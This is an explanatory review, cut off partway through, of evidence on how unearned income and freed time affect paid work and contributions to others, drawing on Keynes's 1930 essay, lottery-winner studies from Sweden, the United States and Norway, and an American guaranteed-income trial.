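# What People Do When They No Longer Need to Work: The Evidence

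## The question and the kinds of evidence that bear on it

Most adults do paid work because they need the income, and most of what they do for strangers is part of that work. Interviewers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) ask a national sample of people in the United States aged 15 and over to go through the previous day activity by activity, a method researchers call a time diary. In 2025, people averaged 3.0 hours of work a day, about 7 minutes of volunteering, and about 9 minutes of helping people in other households. If machines took over the 3.0 hours of work, would the 16 minutes of volunteering and help grow, shrink, or stay the same?

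*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes the extreme case, an economy in which people have no part in making things or managing the machines that make them. Nobody has lived in such an economy, so the evidence has to come from people who have come near it in some respect: lottery winners, people who get regular cash payments, retirees and heirs. These groups have unearned income, meaning money they receive without working for it. People without jobs are also relevant because they have the free time, though usually not the money.

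Someone who no longer needs to earn money can contribute by doing unpaid work for others, can rest and enjoy it, or can drift, passing the time without much pleasure or purpose. The same person may do all three in one week, so the question is how much of each people do and who benefits.

### Keynes's forecast

The classic statement of the problem is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. He first gave it as a talk in 1928 and turned his notes into a lecture in June 1930, during the Depression. Keynes focused on long-term growth rather than the slump. He noted that capital growing by 2 percent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a century, and he predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030.

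Keynes thought that what people would do with such wealth depended on their needs. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may have no limit, but he thought people could satisfy the absolute ones and would then turn their energies elsewhere. They would still want a little work to feel content, and three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough.

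The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted has not arrived. Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, judges the prediction far off the mark, and Bureau of Labor Statistics figures support this for the United States. Full-time workers there averaged 8.1 hours on the days they worked in 2025. Averaged over everyone aged 15 and over, including retired people and students, work still came to about 21 hours a week. Keynes's own distinction suggests one reason. If people earn partly to keep up with or overtake each other, everyone getting richer doesn't free them from that need.

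The essay's predictions about behaviour matter more here, and they are mixed. Keynes quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever, and doubted that she would like it. He dreaded a general "nervous breakdown" among people bred to strive, and thought he already saw one among well-off wives whose money had deprived them of household tasks. He called the rich humanity's "advance guard" in a life of leisure, and thought most of them had failed badly at it. Yet he expected later generations to do better, and thought it would still make sense to pursue economic gain for others once nobody needed to pursue it for themselves.

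Keynes based all of this on his impressions of the wealthy of his day. But he specified that the rich who had failed were those with an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties." This suggests that people deteriorate because nobody expects anything of them, more than because money spoils them. If money were the cause, a lottery winner who keeps a job and a place in the local choir should deteriorate too. If missing ties are the cause, that winner should be fine, and the person at risk is someone who loses a job, however much money they have.

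Keynes also thought the real moral change would come only once freedom from economic need had become general, because people's duties to their neighbours would not change until then. So studies of isolated lucky individuals can neither confirm nor refute him on that point.

### What counts as doing something for others

Prosocial contribution means unpaid activity or giving that benefits people outside one's household. It covers volunteering, helping neighbours, donations and unpaid public office. Care within the household is counted separately.

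Researchers define prosocial behaviour in different ways, and many don't define it at all. According to *The effect of conversation on altruism*, a review by Pfattheicher and colleagues found that more than 74 percent of articles on prosocial behaviour or altruism contained no relevant definition. The same paper uses a broad definition from the psychologist Batson and colleagues, which covers any action intended to benefit one or more people other than oneself, and so includes cooking for one's own child. Psychologists usually exclude paid service jobs because professional obligation motivates them, according to *Prosocial Involvement as a Positive Youth Development Construct*.

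Statisticians have needed a stricter definition. The *Volunteer work measurement guide* (2021) from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, uses the international definition of volunteer work, "any unpaid, non-compulsory activity to produce goods or provide services for others." A stipend worth a third or more of the local market wage makes the work paid. Court-ordered community service and unpaid work required by a training course are compulsory. The "others" must be organisations or people outside the volunteer's household and family. Voting and demonstrating are not volunteer work, though organising a demonstration for free is, and giving money does not count as work.

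Prosocial contribution is therefore broader than volunteer work as the ILO defines it, because it includes donations. It also includes help for relatives in other households, which is an important difference when studying retirees. Under the ILO's definition, a grandmother who minds her grandchildren in their own home does no volunteer work, because they are family. Time diaries in the United States record her as helping people in another household, and she counts as a contributor here.

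To separate leisure from household production, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, asks whether someone would pay a third person to do the activity. Childcare is household production because parents pay others to do it, while watching television is leisure because nobody pays another person to watch it for them. The time-use survey's coders follow similar lines and record watching television with one's child as leisure rather than childcare.

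Moving these lines can change the answer. In 2025, American adults living with children under 6 spent 3.3 hours a day caring for and helping those children if they had no job, and 1.7 hours if they had one. This gap doesn't show that losing a job makes people better parents, as many of them presumably left work to look after a child. The parents without jobs look like large contributors under Batson's definition, but their extra 1.6 hours add nothing under the definition of prosocial contribution. Counting care separately avoids both overstating their contribution and treating them as idle.

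Measurement matters about as much as definition. UNV, the United Nations volunteering programme, estimated in 2026 that 34.5 percent of the world's working-age people volunteer in a given month, up from 14.9 percent in its 2022 report. UNV attributes the jump to method, above all to a new survey with better questions about help people give directly, without an organisation. By its estimate, 25 percent of working-age people help directly and only 11.7 percent through organisations. A study that counts only membership of charities will miss most volunteering.

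Time diaries cover one day, so someone who helps at a food bank once a month has about a one-in-thirty chance of recording it. For this reason, the ILO advises against using diaries to count volunteers. The problem is much smaller when estimating average hours across a large population, because the days that diaries miss and the days they catch balance out.

### What extra money does to work

Economists split the effect of money on work into two parts. The income effect is the change in how much people work because they have more money, with the wage unchanged. The substitution effect is the change in how much they work because an hour of work pays more or less than before.

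In an invented example, Ruth works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks at $20 an hour and earns $40,000 a year. A fund starts to pay her $10,000 a year, whether or not she works. She cuts her week to 36 hours and earns $36,000. Her wage hasn't changed, so this is a pure income effect. The usual measure of this effect is the marginal propensity to earn, the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. Ruth's is minus 0.4, because her earnings fell by $4,000 when she received $10,000.

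Under a different scheme, the fund guarantees Ruth $30,000 and takes back 50 cents for every dollar she earns. At her old hours she would again receive $10,000. But if she works four fewer hours a week, she loses $80 in wages and gets $40 back from the fund, so the time off costs her $40 instead of $80. The substitution effect now encourages her to work less, in addition to the income effect. A guaranteed minimum that shrinks at a set rate as earnings rise is called a negative income tax.

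A change in the wage sets off both effects together, because a raise makes each hour more rewarding and also makes the worker richer. In the standard model of labour supply they add up:

total response of hours to the wage = substitution response + marginal propensity to earn

with the two responses expressed as the percentage change in hours for a 1 percent rise in the wage. If the substitution response is 0.3 and the marginal propensity to earn is minus 0.2, a 10 percent raise lengthens the working week by just 1 percent. Someone who sees hours barely move when wages rise might conclude that people don't care about money, when in fact two sizeable effects have nearly cancelled.

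A guaranteed income is regular cash without conditions on its use, usually paid to a selected group for a limited time. Its effects depend largely on the size of the income effect, which is the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. *Panel Estimation of Taxable Income Elasticities with Heterogeneity and Endogenous Budget Sets* (2025) illustrates this by contrasting an income effect of zero with one of minus 0.5. With a payment of $10,000, earnings would not change in the first case and would fall by $5,000 in the second.

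The same average fall in earnings can come about in different ways. Imagine two towns, each with ten workers like Ruth who receive the unconditional $10,000. In one town all ten cut four hours a week. In the other, nine change nothing and one quits. Earnings fall by $40,000 in both towns, so the marginal propensity to earn is minus 0.4 in both. Economists say the first town adjusted on the intensive margin (how many hours people work if they work) and the second on the extensive margin (whether they work at all). The towns are very different for Keynes's question. In the first, ten people have a free half-day and still have their colleagues, while in the second, one person has lost the structure of the week and may or may not have found another.

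The earnings don't show what people in either town did with their extra free time. Tax records show that Ruth stopped working on Friday afternoons, but not whether she spent them at the food bank or on the sofa. A study of hours and earnings can therefore only measure how much time became free.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

People often argue about automation by citing whichever group supports their view, such as lottery winners who kept their jobs, unemployed men who watch television, busy pensioners, or idle heirs. These groups differ in their circumstances as well as their temperament.

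Lottery winners and people in cash trials have more money, and their jobs are still there. They can keep working, cut back or leave, and most of their friends and neighbours go on working. Studies of them are therefore the best way to isolate the effect of money, but a poor test of life without jobs.

Retirement frees people's time, and a pension replaces much of their income. It is also more socially accepted than other ways of not working, because people don't expect a 70-year-old to have a job. Retirees are older and on average in worse health than workers, so their habits are a limited guide to what a 30-year-old would do without work.

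Unemployment takes away a person's job and much of their income, generally against their will. If unemployed people withdraw from their communities, the cause could be lack of money, shame, or the loss of a daily routine, and comparing them with employed people can't separate these causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' "not employed" category can make the effects of unemployment even harder to identify, because it combines unemployed people with everyone outside the labour force, including pensioners and students.

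Keynes had in mind people born into wealth. Such heirs may never have needed to earn, and their money came with a particular upbringing, schooling and set of expectations. Economists call it the "Carnegie effect" when an inheritance reduces work, after the industrialist Andrew Carnegie. *Heterogeneous earning responses to inheritance* (2022) recounts that he saw this as the drawback of leaving a fortune to one's children.

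If an economy automated most jobs and shared out the proceeds, people of every age would lose their jobs at the same time, as the unemployed do, but keep an income, as pensioners do. None of these kinds of evidence matches that situation exactly.

### How researchers tell causes from coincidences

Comparing rich people with poor people provides little evidence of how money changes behavior, because whatever made some people rich may also shape how they work and whom they help. Researchers therefore look for cases in which people get money or free time almost by chance.

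Lotteries are useful evidence because a win changes one household's unearned income without changing its wages or preferences, as Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) explain in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*. Other windfalls are harder to interpret. A change in benefits or a bequest may be temporary or expected, or it may reach many people at once and so affect the local labour market. Golosov and colleagues compare winners before and after the win, and check the result against people who have not yet won but will in a later year.

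Lottery winnings are not entirely random, because people who buy more tickets win more, and they may differ from those who buy few. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, deal with this by comparing only players who had the same chances. One of their Swedish sources is a type of bank account that paid prizes instead of interest, with one ticket for every 100 kronor in the account. Richer savers held more tickets, but among the 1,509 people who won exactly one fixed prize in the December 1990 draw, the size of the prize depended on luck and not on the balance. The researchers test this by checking whether winners' sex, education, age and earnings from the year before predict how much they won, which they should not if luck alone set the amounts.

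Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) had to assume more in an older and much smaller American study of people who won major and minor prizes in the Massachusetts lottery. According to *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models* (2020), they treated the size of the prize as good as random after adjusting for personal characteristics that stand in for how often someone bought tickets. That is reasonable, but less reliable than adjusting for the number of tickets each person bought.

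In a randomised trial, researchers recruit people and draw lots to decide who gets cash and who gets little or nothing. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, so later differences between them come from the payment or from chance. Researchers can also ask participants about things that tax records omit, such as how they spend their days and whether they help their neighbours. The drawbacks are that most trials end after a few years, as the participants know, and that people may exaggerate their good deeds when a researcher asks about them.

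Pension rules let researchers estimate the effects of retirement without assigning people to retire at random. People a month short of the pension age are nearly the same as people a month past it, except that only the older group can draw a pension. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of people just below the pension age have retired and 20 percent volunteer, compared with 50 percent and 23 percent just above it. Retirement rises by 20 percentage points and volunteering by 3. Dividing 3 by 20 gives an estimate that retiring raised volunteering by 15 percentage points among the people who retired because of the rule. The estimate is unreliable if something else that affects volunteering also changes at that age. It also covers only people who retire when the rules let them, and only the period soon after they retire.

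Chance is less helpful for studying unemployment and inherited wealth. Researchers can follow workers through a factory closure, in which good and bad employees alike lose their jobs, but a closure often damages the whole town as well. With inheritance, *Heterogeneous earning responses to inheritance* points out that in the textbook model a bequest should have no effect on earnings when it arrives, because heirs who expected it have already adjusted. Comparing their earnings before and after the transfer would miss anything they had done differently since the age of 20 because they knew the money was coming.

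## Lottery winners: paid work, giving and public life

A lottery prize makes people richer without changing their wages or jobs. Studies of winners can therefore show how much paid work people give up when they have more money, and whether they then give more of their money or time to others.

### Who plays, and how much they win

Playing lotteries was so common in Sweden that differences between gamblers and other people are not a serious problem for studies of winners there. Cesarini and colleagues pooled winners from three lotteries. Most held savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, and about half of all Swedes had such an account in the late 1980s. A second group subscribed to Kombi, a monthly lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party. The researchers compared each big Kombi winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number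 of tickets. The third group had won a place on a morning television show with a Triss scratch card, and on the show they drew another ticket that set the size of their prize.

The players were 48.6 years old on average, about seven years older than the population average. Compared with other Swedes of the same age and sex, they were more often Nordic-born and, apart from the savers, less educated. Their incomes and marital status were similar.

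American winners also look fairly ordinary. Golosov and colleagues used tax forms reporting large state lottery prizes to follow 90,731 working-age people who won at least $30,000. Two years before winning, these winners earned $34,541 on average and 79 percent had a job, compared with $33,005 and 80 percent for all working-age tax filers. They were more often single and male. Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, estimate that up to 70 percent of people in Norway play at least sometimes, though winners there are older, less educated and more often men than other Norwegians.

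Very few winners could have stopped working for good. Fewer than 9 percent of the Swedish players won more than 10,000 kronor (about $1,400), and the estimates rest largely on almost 1,500 prizes above a million kronor ($140,000). The typical American winner in the sample gained about $44,000 after tax, or roughly $1,900 a year if spread over the rest of the winner's life. The average American prize is much larger, worth about $8,000 a year. Golosov and colleagues put popular proposals for a universal basic income in the United States in the same range, at $6,000 to $12,000 a year. These studies are therefore better evidence about a modest income on top of wages than about complete financial independence.

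### Swedish winners work slightly less for a long time

The Swedish sample covers 200,937 people who were between 21 and 64 when they played. Cesarini and colleagues used tax records to follow their earnings for ten years after the draw. For every 100 kronor won, winners earned about 1.1 kronor less per year before tax. The drop came almost immediately and was still there ten years later. A prize of a million kronor reduced annual earnings by about 5.5 percent of the sample average.

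Most of the fall in earnings came from shorter hours. The same million-kronor prize shortened the working week by 1.3 hours, or 4 percent, and barely changed the monthly wage. It also lowered the share of winners in paid work by 2 percentage points over the first five years, and this effect weakened afterward. People who left work account for roughly 40 percent of the fall in earnings in the first five years and 24 percent by the tenth. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer, occupation or industry. Nor did they move into self-employment, since their income from it also fell.

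Sweden is therefore closer to the first of the two invented towns described earlier, where everyone works a few hours less and keeps their colleagues. Surprisingly, men and women also responded about equally, as did people with and without a college education.

The form of the payment also made little difference to how much winners cut their earnings. Some Triss winners got a lump sum, while others got between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years. The monthly prize is about as close as a lottery comes to a basic income, and its winners reduced their earnings about as much, per krona of value, as lump-sum winners did. Only 569 people won the monthly prize, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

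The researchers' records stop too early to show the effect over a whole working life, so they estimated it with a model, which assumes that people can save and borrow freely, retire at 65 and die at 80. In the model, someone who wins 100 kronor at age 20 earns 17 kronor less, after tax, over the rest of their life (a lifetime marginal propensity to earn of minus 0.17). The reduction is 12 kronor for someone who wins at 40, 9 kronor at 50 and 4 kronor at 60. The reduction at 60 is small mainly because only five working years remain in which to cut back.

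The figures for young winners are the least reliable because the model gets the pattern by age wrong. It predicts that winners aged 21 to 34 will earn 0.38 kronor less a year after tax for every 100 won, but in the first five years they earned 0.73 less. For winners aged 55 to 64, it predicts a loss of 0.58, but the actual loss was 0.38. The observed differences between age groups could be due to chance. But if a 28-year-old's earnings stayed lower by the observed amount until 65, the total loss would be about 27 kronor per 100 won, well above the model's figure.

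Winners' spouses also worked less, though the change was smaller. Married winners reduced their annual earnings by 0.97 kronor per 100 won, and their spouses reduced theirs by 0.41. (The paper's text gives 0.52 for spouses, but only 0.41 fits its other figures.) The gap between winner and spouse was even larger among couples who had both played in the same draw, although it shouldn't matter which of them won if couples treat the prize as shared money. In the two lotteries with clear ticket ownership, married winners kept around 80 percent of the prize wealth in their own names. The person who controls the money apparently takes most of the time off, which suggests that it matters whether a cash scheme pays individuals or households.

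### American winners cut back more, and the poorest are likeliest to quit

American winners reacted more strongly. In the first full year after the win, they earned about 10 percent less than they otherwise would have, and the gap widened slightly in later years. Golosov and colleagues estimate that household earnings fall by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period. The household also pays about 10 cents less tax on its earnings, so its spending rises by about 60 cents.

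Households in the top quarter of the income distribution gave up 67 cents of earnings per extra dollar, while those in the bottom quarter gave up 31 cents. But Golosov and colleagues found that $100,000 of extra wealth reduced the chance of having a job by 5.2 percentage points for winners in the bottom quarter and by only 2.3 points for those in the top quarter. Low earners who reacted tended to stop working, whereas high earners tended to keep working and earn less. Presumably a prize can replace a small wage more easily than a large one. The low earners matter more for Keynes's question because they are more likely to lose the routine and company of a job.

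Each additional dollar also had less effect as prizes grew. Household earnings fell by more than $5.50 a year per $100 won among people who won between $30,000 and $300,000, but by less than $1 among those who won over a million. Earnings can't fall below zero, so once someone has quit, a larger prize can't reduce them further. An average based mostly on modest prizes would overstate how much each dollar of a very large payment would reduce paid work.

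Winners close to retirement age were more likely to stop working. Even without a prize, about 43 percent of those aged 62 to 64 would have left work for at least a year, and each $100,000 won raised that share by about 5 percentage points. Prizes barely changed how many claimed their public pension early. The Swedish researchers found no clear effect on retirement, which they attribute to a pension system that steers most people to stop at 65.

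Some American winners started businesses, but only very small ones. An extra $100,000 raised the chance that an employee would begin earning up to $15,000 a year from self-employment by about half a percentage point, from a base of about 3 percent, but had no effect on the chance of earning more than that. The increase was similar for rich and poor winners, so lack of capital is probably not the main thing that stops people from starting a business. Golosov and colleagues suspect that the new owners value the work for reasons other than profit. Such a business could be a hobby or a service that neighbours are glad to have, and tax returns don't show which.

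With an extra $10,000 of unearned income a year, winners who stayed employed were also about 2 percentage points more likely to have moved to an employer that pays less on average, and about 2 points less likely to have moved to one that pays more. The researchers take this as a sign that winners accept lower pay in exchange for better working conditions. Some may have moved to work they considered more useful, but the data don't include what the employers do.

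American winners don't appear to have lost the ties that Keynes thought the idle rich lacked. Each $100,000 won made single people 0.8 percentage points more likely to marry and married people 0.7 points less likely to divorce. Winners moved more often in the year after the win, but mostly within the same county.

### Why the two countries' figures look so far apart

Much of the gap between the Swedish and American headline results comes from different ways of counting. Swedish winners give up earnings equal to 1 percent of a prize per year, or between 4 and 17 percent over a lifetime, while American winners give up 50 cents for every dollar.

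Golosov and colleagues estimate that for every $100 won in a lottery, American households in the bottom quarter of incomes earn $1.30 less a year and those in the top quarter earn $3.10 less. A prize of $100,000 after tax would therefore reduce yearly earnings by $1,300 for a household in the bottom quarter and $3,100 for one in the top quarter.

But nobody expects a sensible winner to spend the whole prize in a year. The researchers' main method assumes that people spread it evenly over the rest of their lives, which they take to end at 80, and that the unspent part earns 2.5 percent a year above inflation. The yearly income from the prize is then

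yearly income = prize × [r / (1 + r)] / [1 − 1 / (1 + r)^n]

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years, counting the current one. A winner aged 44, the average in the sample, has n = 37. The first bracket is 0.0244 and the second is 0.599, so the prize provides about $4,070 a year.

The poorer household thus earns $1,300 less for $4,070 of unearned income, or 32 cents less per dollar. The richer one earns $3,100 less, or 76 cents per dollar. These figures are near the researchers' estimates of 31 and 67 cents, which allow for each winner's actual age. If the richer winner were 50, the prize would provide about $4,560 a year and the ratio would drop to 68 cents. The richer household's drop in earnings can therefore be described either as 3 percent of the prize per year or as about two-thirds of each dollar of unearned income.

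Including spouses' earnings, Swedish households earned 1.3 kronor less a year for every 100 kronor won, the same rate as the poorest quarter of Americans. At that rate, a $100,000 prize reduces earnings by $1,300 a year or, by the same conversion, about 32 cents per dollar of yearly income from the prize.

Cesarini and colleagues report much smaller figures because they divide the total earnings lost until retirement by the whole prize, count only the winner's earnings, and use income after tax. In a simplified version of their calculation, the average winner has 16.4 years of work left and loses 0.576 kronor a year after tax for every 100 won. The total loss is 9.4 kronor per 100, or about 9 cents per dollar.

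Older winners lose less in total earnings because they have fewer working years left. If an American winner's household earned $2,300 less a year (the average drop for a $100,000 prize) from the age of 44 to 65, it would lose about $48,000, almost half the prize. If the winner were 60, the same yearly loss would last five years and total $11,500. The rest of the prize would pay for years in which the winner wouldn't have been earning anyway.

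Golosov and colleagues changed one definition at a time to see how much of the gap remained. For Sweden, they reran the Swedish team's model for a 30-year-old winner.

| Change in yearly earnings per extra dollar of unearned income | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Winner's earnings before tax | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| The same, with 1.5% interest instead of 2.5% | −0.49 | −0.28 |
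| The same, after tax | −0.41 | −0.14 |

Tax matters most in the Swedish column because Swedish taxes take a large share of pay. A worker who earns 100 kronor less loses much less than 100 kronor of take-home pay. Even when both are defined the same way, the Swedish response is about 40 percent smaller than the American one, and the researchers warn against using one country's estimate to predict behaviour in another. A government budgeting for a cash scheme needs the figure before tax, since it includes the tax revenue lost when people work less.

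Differences in counting also account for the low figure in the older Massachusetts study by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote. Their main estimate, from 194 winners, was that earnings fell by 11 cents per dollar of unearned income, which economists often cited as proof that income effects are tiny. But the study measured prizes before tax, although American winners pay income tax on them, and assumed an interest rate of 10 percent, which makes a given prize look like a much larger yearly income. When Golosov and colleagues applied the same choices to their own data, their estimate fell from 52 cents to 13.

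The assumption of even spending is the most doubtful, but it seems reasonable for Golosov and colleagues' sample of American winners. Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2020), in *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets*, found that Norwegian winners' spending peaked in the year of the win and returned to normal within five years. If the American winners had used up $100,000 in five years, or about $20,000 a year, a $2,300 fall in earnings would amount to only 12 cents per dollar. But when Golosov and colleagues estimated winners' remaining wealth from their interest, dividends and other capital income, they found that winners used about $8,300 a year, against $7,500 under even spending. The Swedish evidence also fits slow spending, because winners had not returned to their old hours after ten years, as they probably would have if they had spent all the money.

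### Giving money away

The earnings studies show that winners use part of a prize to work less and spend much of the rest. The American spending figure is whatever the household didn't save or pay in tax, so it includes any gifts to charity or relatives.

In *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving*, Geys and Sørensen (2025) used Norwegian records to follow lottery winners' donations between 1993 and 2021. Small prizes had no meaningful effect. After prizes above $10,000, winners were more likely to donate and gave larger amounts, and those who donated gave a larger share of their annual income. These increases were long-lasting.

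The two researchers argue that this fits people who think of a large prize as a long-term addition to their annual income, like the American winners who spread theirs out. It might also help explain why the share of income given rose. Someone who treats a few thousand dollars of prize money as part of this year's income will give more than their pay alone would suggest, without having become more generous.

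An Ethiopian study supports that cautious reading. In *Wealth and charitable giving*, Kotsadam and Somville (2024) report offering winners and losers of a large housing lottery the chance to donate to charity. The winners had become much wealthier but were no more likely to donate. Those who did gave slightly more money, but not a larger share of their wealth. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because winners can't easily give away part of a home, and a single offer from researchers is different from years of ordinary donations. Together they suggest that richer people give more because they have more, and that winning doesn't make people selfish. Neither gives much reason to expect that a general rise in wealth would make society far more generous.

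### Voting, public office and taxes

Lottery winners might also use their freedom from work to take part in politics, since the rich vote and hold office more often than the poor. In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) tested this by matching more than 400,000 Swedish lottery players to voting records and to lists of all party nominees for local, regional and national office.

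Winning $100,000 had no statistically significant effect on voting. The estimated change in turnout was an increase of 0.1 percentage points in national elections and a decrease of 0.6 points in elections to the European Parliament. In the general population, turnout in national elections rises from about 65 percent among the poorest to 95 percent among the richest. The researchers could rule out an effect of money even a quarter as strong as that pattern implies.

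Candidacy is a better measure of contribution than voting, because it takes time and can lead to public duties. In Sweden most political work happens outside office hours. People in the highest income percentile are almost six times as likely to be candidates as those in the lowest. Yet winning an extra $100,000 again had no detectable effect. The estimated change in a winner's chance of being nominated was minus 0.06 percentage points, from a base of 2.1 percent. Winners' children were no more politically active either. Parties choose the candidates, so in principle more winners could have volunteered and been turned down, but it would be odd for parties to reject people because they had won a lottery. More likely, well-off people run for office because of their education, confidence or connections, which lottery money does not provide.

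The Norwegian voting study by Geys and Sørensen found that a prize of more than 100,000 kroner raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points if it came within the two years before an election. Earlier wins had no clear effect. The typical prize in this group was 250,000 kroner, about 60 percent of a median annual income. If money alone explained why richer Norwegians vote more, such a prize should have raised turnout by 9 to 13 points. Most of the increase came from people aged 66 and over, and the researchers suggest that extra income helps some elderly people to keep voting.

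The Swedish and Norwegian results may be compatible. Swedish records of individual votes are digitized for only a few elections, so the first election with records after a win could come many years later. For someone who played in 1997, it was the 2010 election. By then, a short-lived effect like the Norwegian one would have disappeared.

Winning money changed some opinions. Brännlund and colleagues used a survey that Statistics Sweden sent to 4,820 lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and 69 percent replied. The invitation didn't mention lotteries. Winners of large prizes were more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, all of which Sweden had abolished in the 2000s. The shift was modest, about 0.04 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) for each $100,000 won. It was larger among recent winners, who presumably had more of the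 money left. Winners did not become more opposed to redistribution in general, less trusting of other people or more tolerant of dishonest behaviour.

The winners seem to have been defending a particular interest, and the researchers interpret the result that way too. This is awkward for plans to support people from taxes on capital, because people who come to own some of that capital may turn against the taxes, even if they still favour equality in the abstract.

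### Satisfaction and unpaid time

Keynes worried that people who didn't need to earn a living would be miserable. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) used the same Swedish survey to study well-being and, according to Brännlund and colleagues, found that winners were more satisfied with their personal finances more than a decade after the win. That contradicts the popular idea that winners squander their prizes and end up worse off. However, someone could be satisfied with their finances and still find their days rather empty.

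The results in this section don't include the hours that winners spend volunteering or helping neighbours, so the lottery evidence on contribution is limited to money, votes and candidacies. The Swedish data do give a sense of how much time winners could contribute, since a prize of $140,000 freed about 1.3 hours a week. If winners gave all of it to people outside their households, they would contribute 11 extra minutes a day, compared with the 16 minutes a day that Americans now spend on volunteering and helping other households. A quarter of it would add less than 3 minutes.

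## Recent guaranteed-income trials: hours, free time and giving

Researchers who run a guaranteed-income trial can ask people how they spent a particular afternoon, which the records on lottery winners don't show. They can also choose whom to pay, so they aren't limited to people who buy lottery tickets, and they can pay a modest monthly sum instead of a jackpot.

Two recent trials, one American and one German, each paid adults aged 21 to 40 about a thousand dollars or euros a month for three years. Their results differ on jobs, giving and happiness. Some of the differences are probably real, but others may only reflect the small number of people paid in Germany.

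The American trial grew partly out of worries about automation. According to Corinth and Mayhew's *Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), Sam Altman, who now runs the AI company OpenAI, suggested in 2016 that new technology might displace enough workers to make a universal basic income necessary, and called for a smaller trial first. He later helped fund the American trial, which OpenResearch, a non-profit research institute, organised in Illinois and Texas.

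### The trial in Illinois and Texas

From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed both groups in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) and substantially revised their results in January 2026. The participants lived in and around Chicago and Dallas and in nearby smaller cities and rural counties. Their household incomes were no more than three times the federal poverty line and averaged $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. At the start, 58 percent had a job, 57 percent lived with children, and the average household had three people.

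All participants began on $50 a month, and a random draw later raised the payment to $1,000 for one in three. The $50 gave the comparison group a reason to stay in touch, and about 96 percent of participants answered the main survey near the end. Recipients kept the full amount however much they earned, so the payments had a pure income effect, unlike the negative income taxes that researchers tested in the 1970s.

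### Fewer people in work

The payments lowered the share of people with a job by 4.1 percentage points. This figure combines participants' survey answers, which showed a fall of 2.3 points, with the records that employers send to state unemployment insurance agencies, which showed a fall of 6.6 points. Those records miss some contract and gig work, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had moved into such jobs, but the researchers found no sign that they had. In 2024, OpenResearch's summary of an earlier version of the paper, the *NBER Working Paper*, put the fall at 2.0 points.

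Recipients also worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, which averaged 30.3 hours, counting people without jobs as zero. Most of this drop seems to come from people who had no job. In the survey, 74 percent of the comparison group had a job, so those with jobs worked about 41 hours a week. If 2.3 percent of people went from 41 hours a week to none, the average would fall by 0.9 hours, almost three quarters of the drop. With the larger combined estimate of 4.1 points, lost jobs would account for all of it.

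This is closer to the invented town where one worker in ten quits than to the one where everybody takes Friday afternoon off. It also fits the American lottery results, in which the poorest winners were the most likely to stop working. Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours. At the start of the trial, 44 percent of participants with jobs said they would prefer more or fewer hours. Someone who can't cut a shift may have to choose between keeping all their hours and quitting.

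Many of these recipients may have taken longer to find their next job rather than quit working. Recipients' spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer on average than the comparison group's 7.8 months, which explains some of the gap. The effect grew during the second and third years, then seemed to shrink near the end of the payments, when recipients stepped up their job search. After the payments stopped, the remaining difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

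The payments did not help recipients find better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues examined 35 aspects of recipients' work, including pay, training, flexibility and treatment by supervisors, and could rule out even small improvements overall. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to start one. The businesses they did start were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in an apartment block.

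Their partners worked less too. Participants and their partners together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week, and partners account for about 1.2 of those hours, about as much as participants themselves. These figures are averages across all participants, only a third of whom lived with a partner when the trial began. On the same average, partners in the comparison group worked 10.4 hours a week, so partners' hours fell by about 11 percent, compared with 4 percent for participants' own. The estimate for partners is imprecise, and it isn't statistically significant after the researchers' correction for testing many outcomes at once.

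Even so, partners cut back on work more here, relative to recipients, than the spouses of Swedish lottery winners did. A monthly payment spent on rent and groceries is harder to keep separate from shared money than a prize in the winner's own name, and when it covers the couple's bills, the partner can afford to work less too.

### What households gave up for each extra dollar

The comparison group received $50 a month, so the extra transfer was 12 × ($1,000 − $50) = $11,400 a year. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' own income, leaving out the transfer, fell by about $1,800 a year and their households' income by about $3,200. Dividing gives the marginal propensity to earn:

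individual: −1,800 / 11,400 = −0.16

household: −3,200 / 11,400 = −0.28

The individual figure combines a fall of about $1,600 in wages with a fall of about $200 in income from other sources, such as self-employment and gig work. The household figure is less reliable. Participants gave their household's whole income as a single number, and their answers imply a fall of about $4,300. When they answered a similarly broad question about their own income, the implied fall was $2,400, a third more than the $1,800 the researchers prefer. The researchers therefore reduced the household figure in the same proportion, to about $3,200 (4,300 × 1,800 / 2,400). This adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that people misjudge their household's income in the same way as their own. Without it, the estimate would be that the household gave up 38 cents per extra dollar instead of 28.

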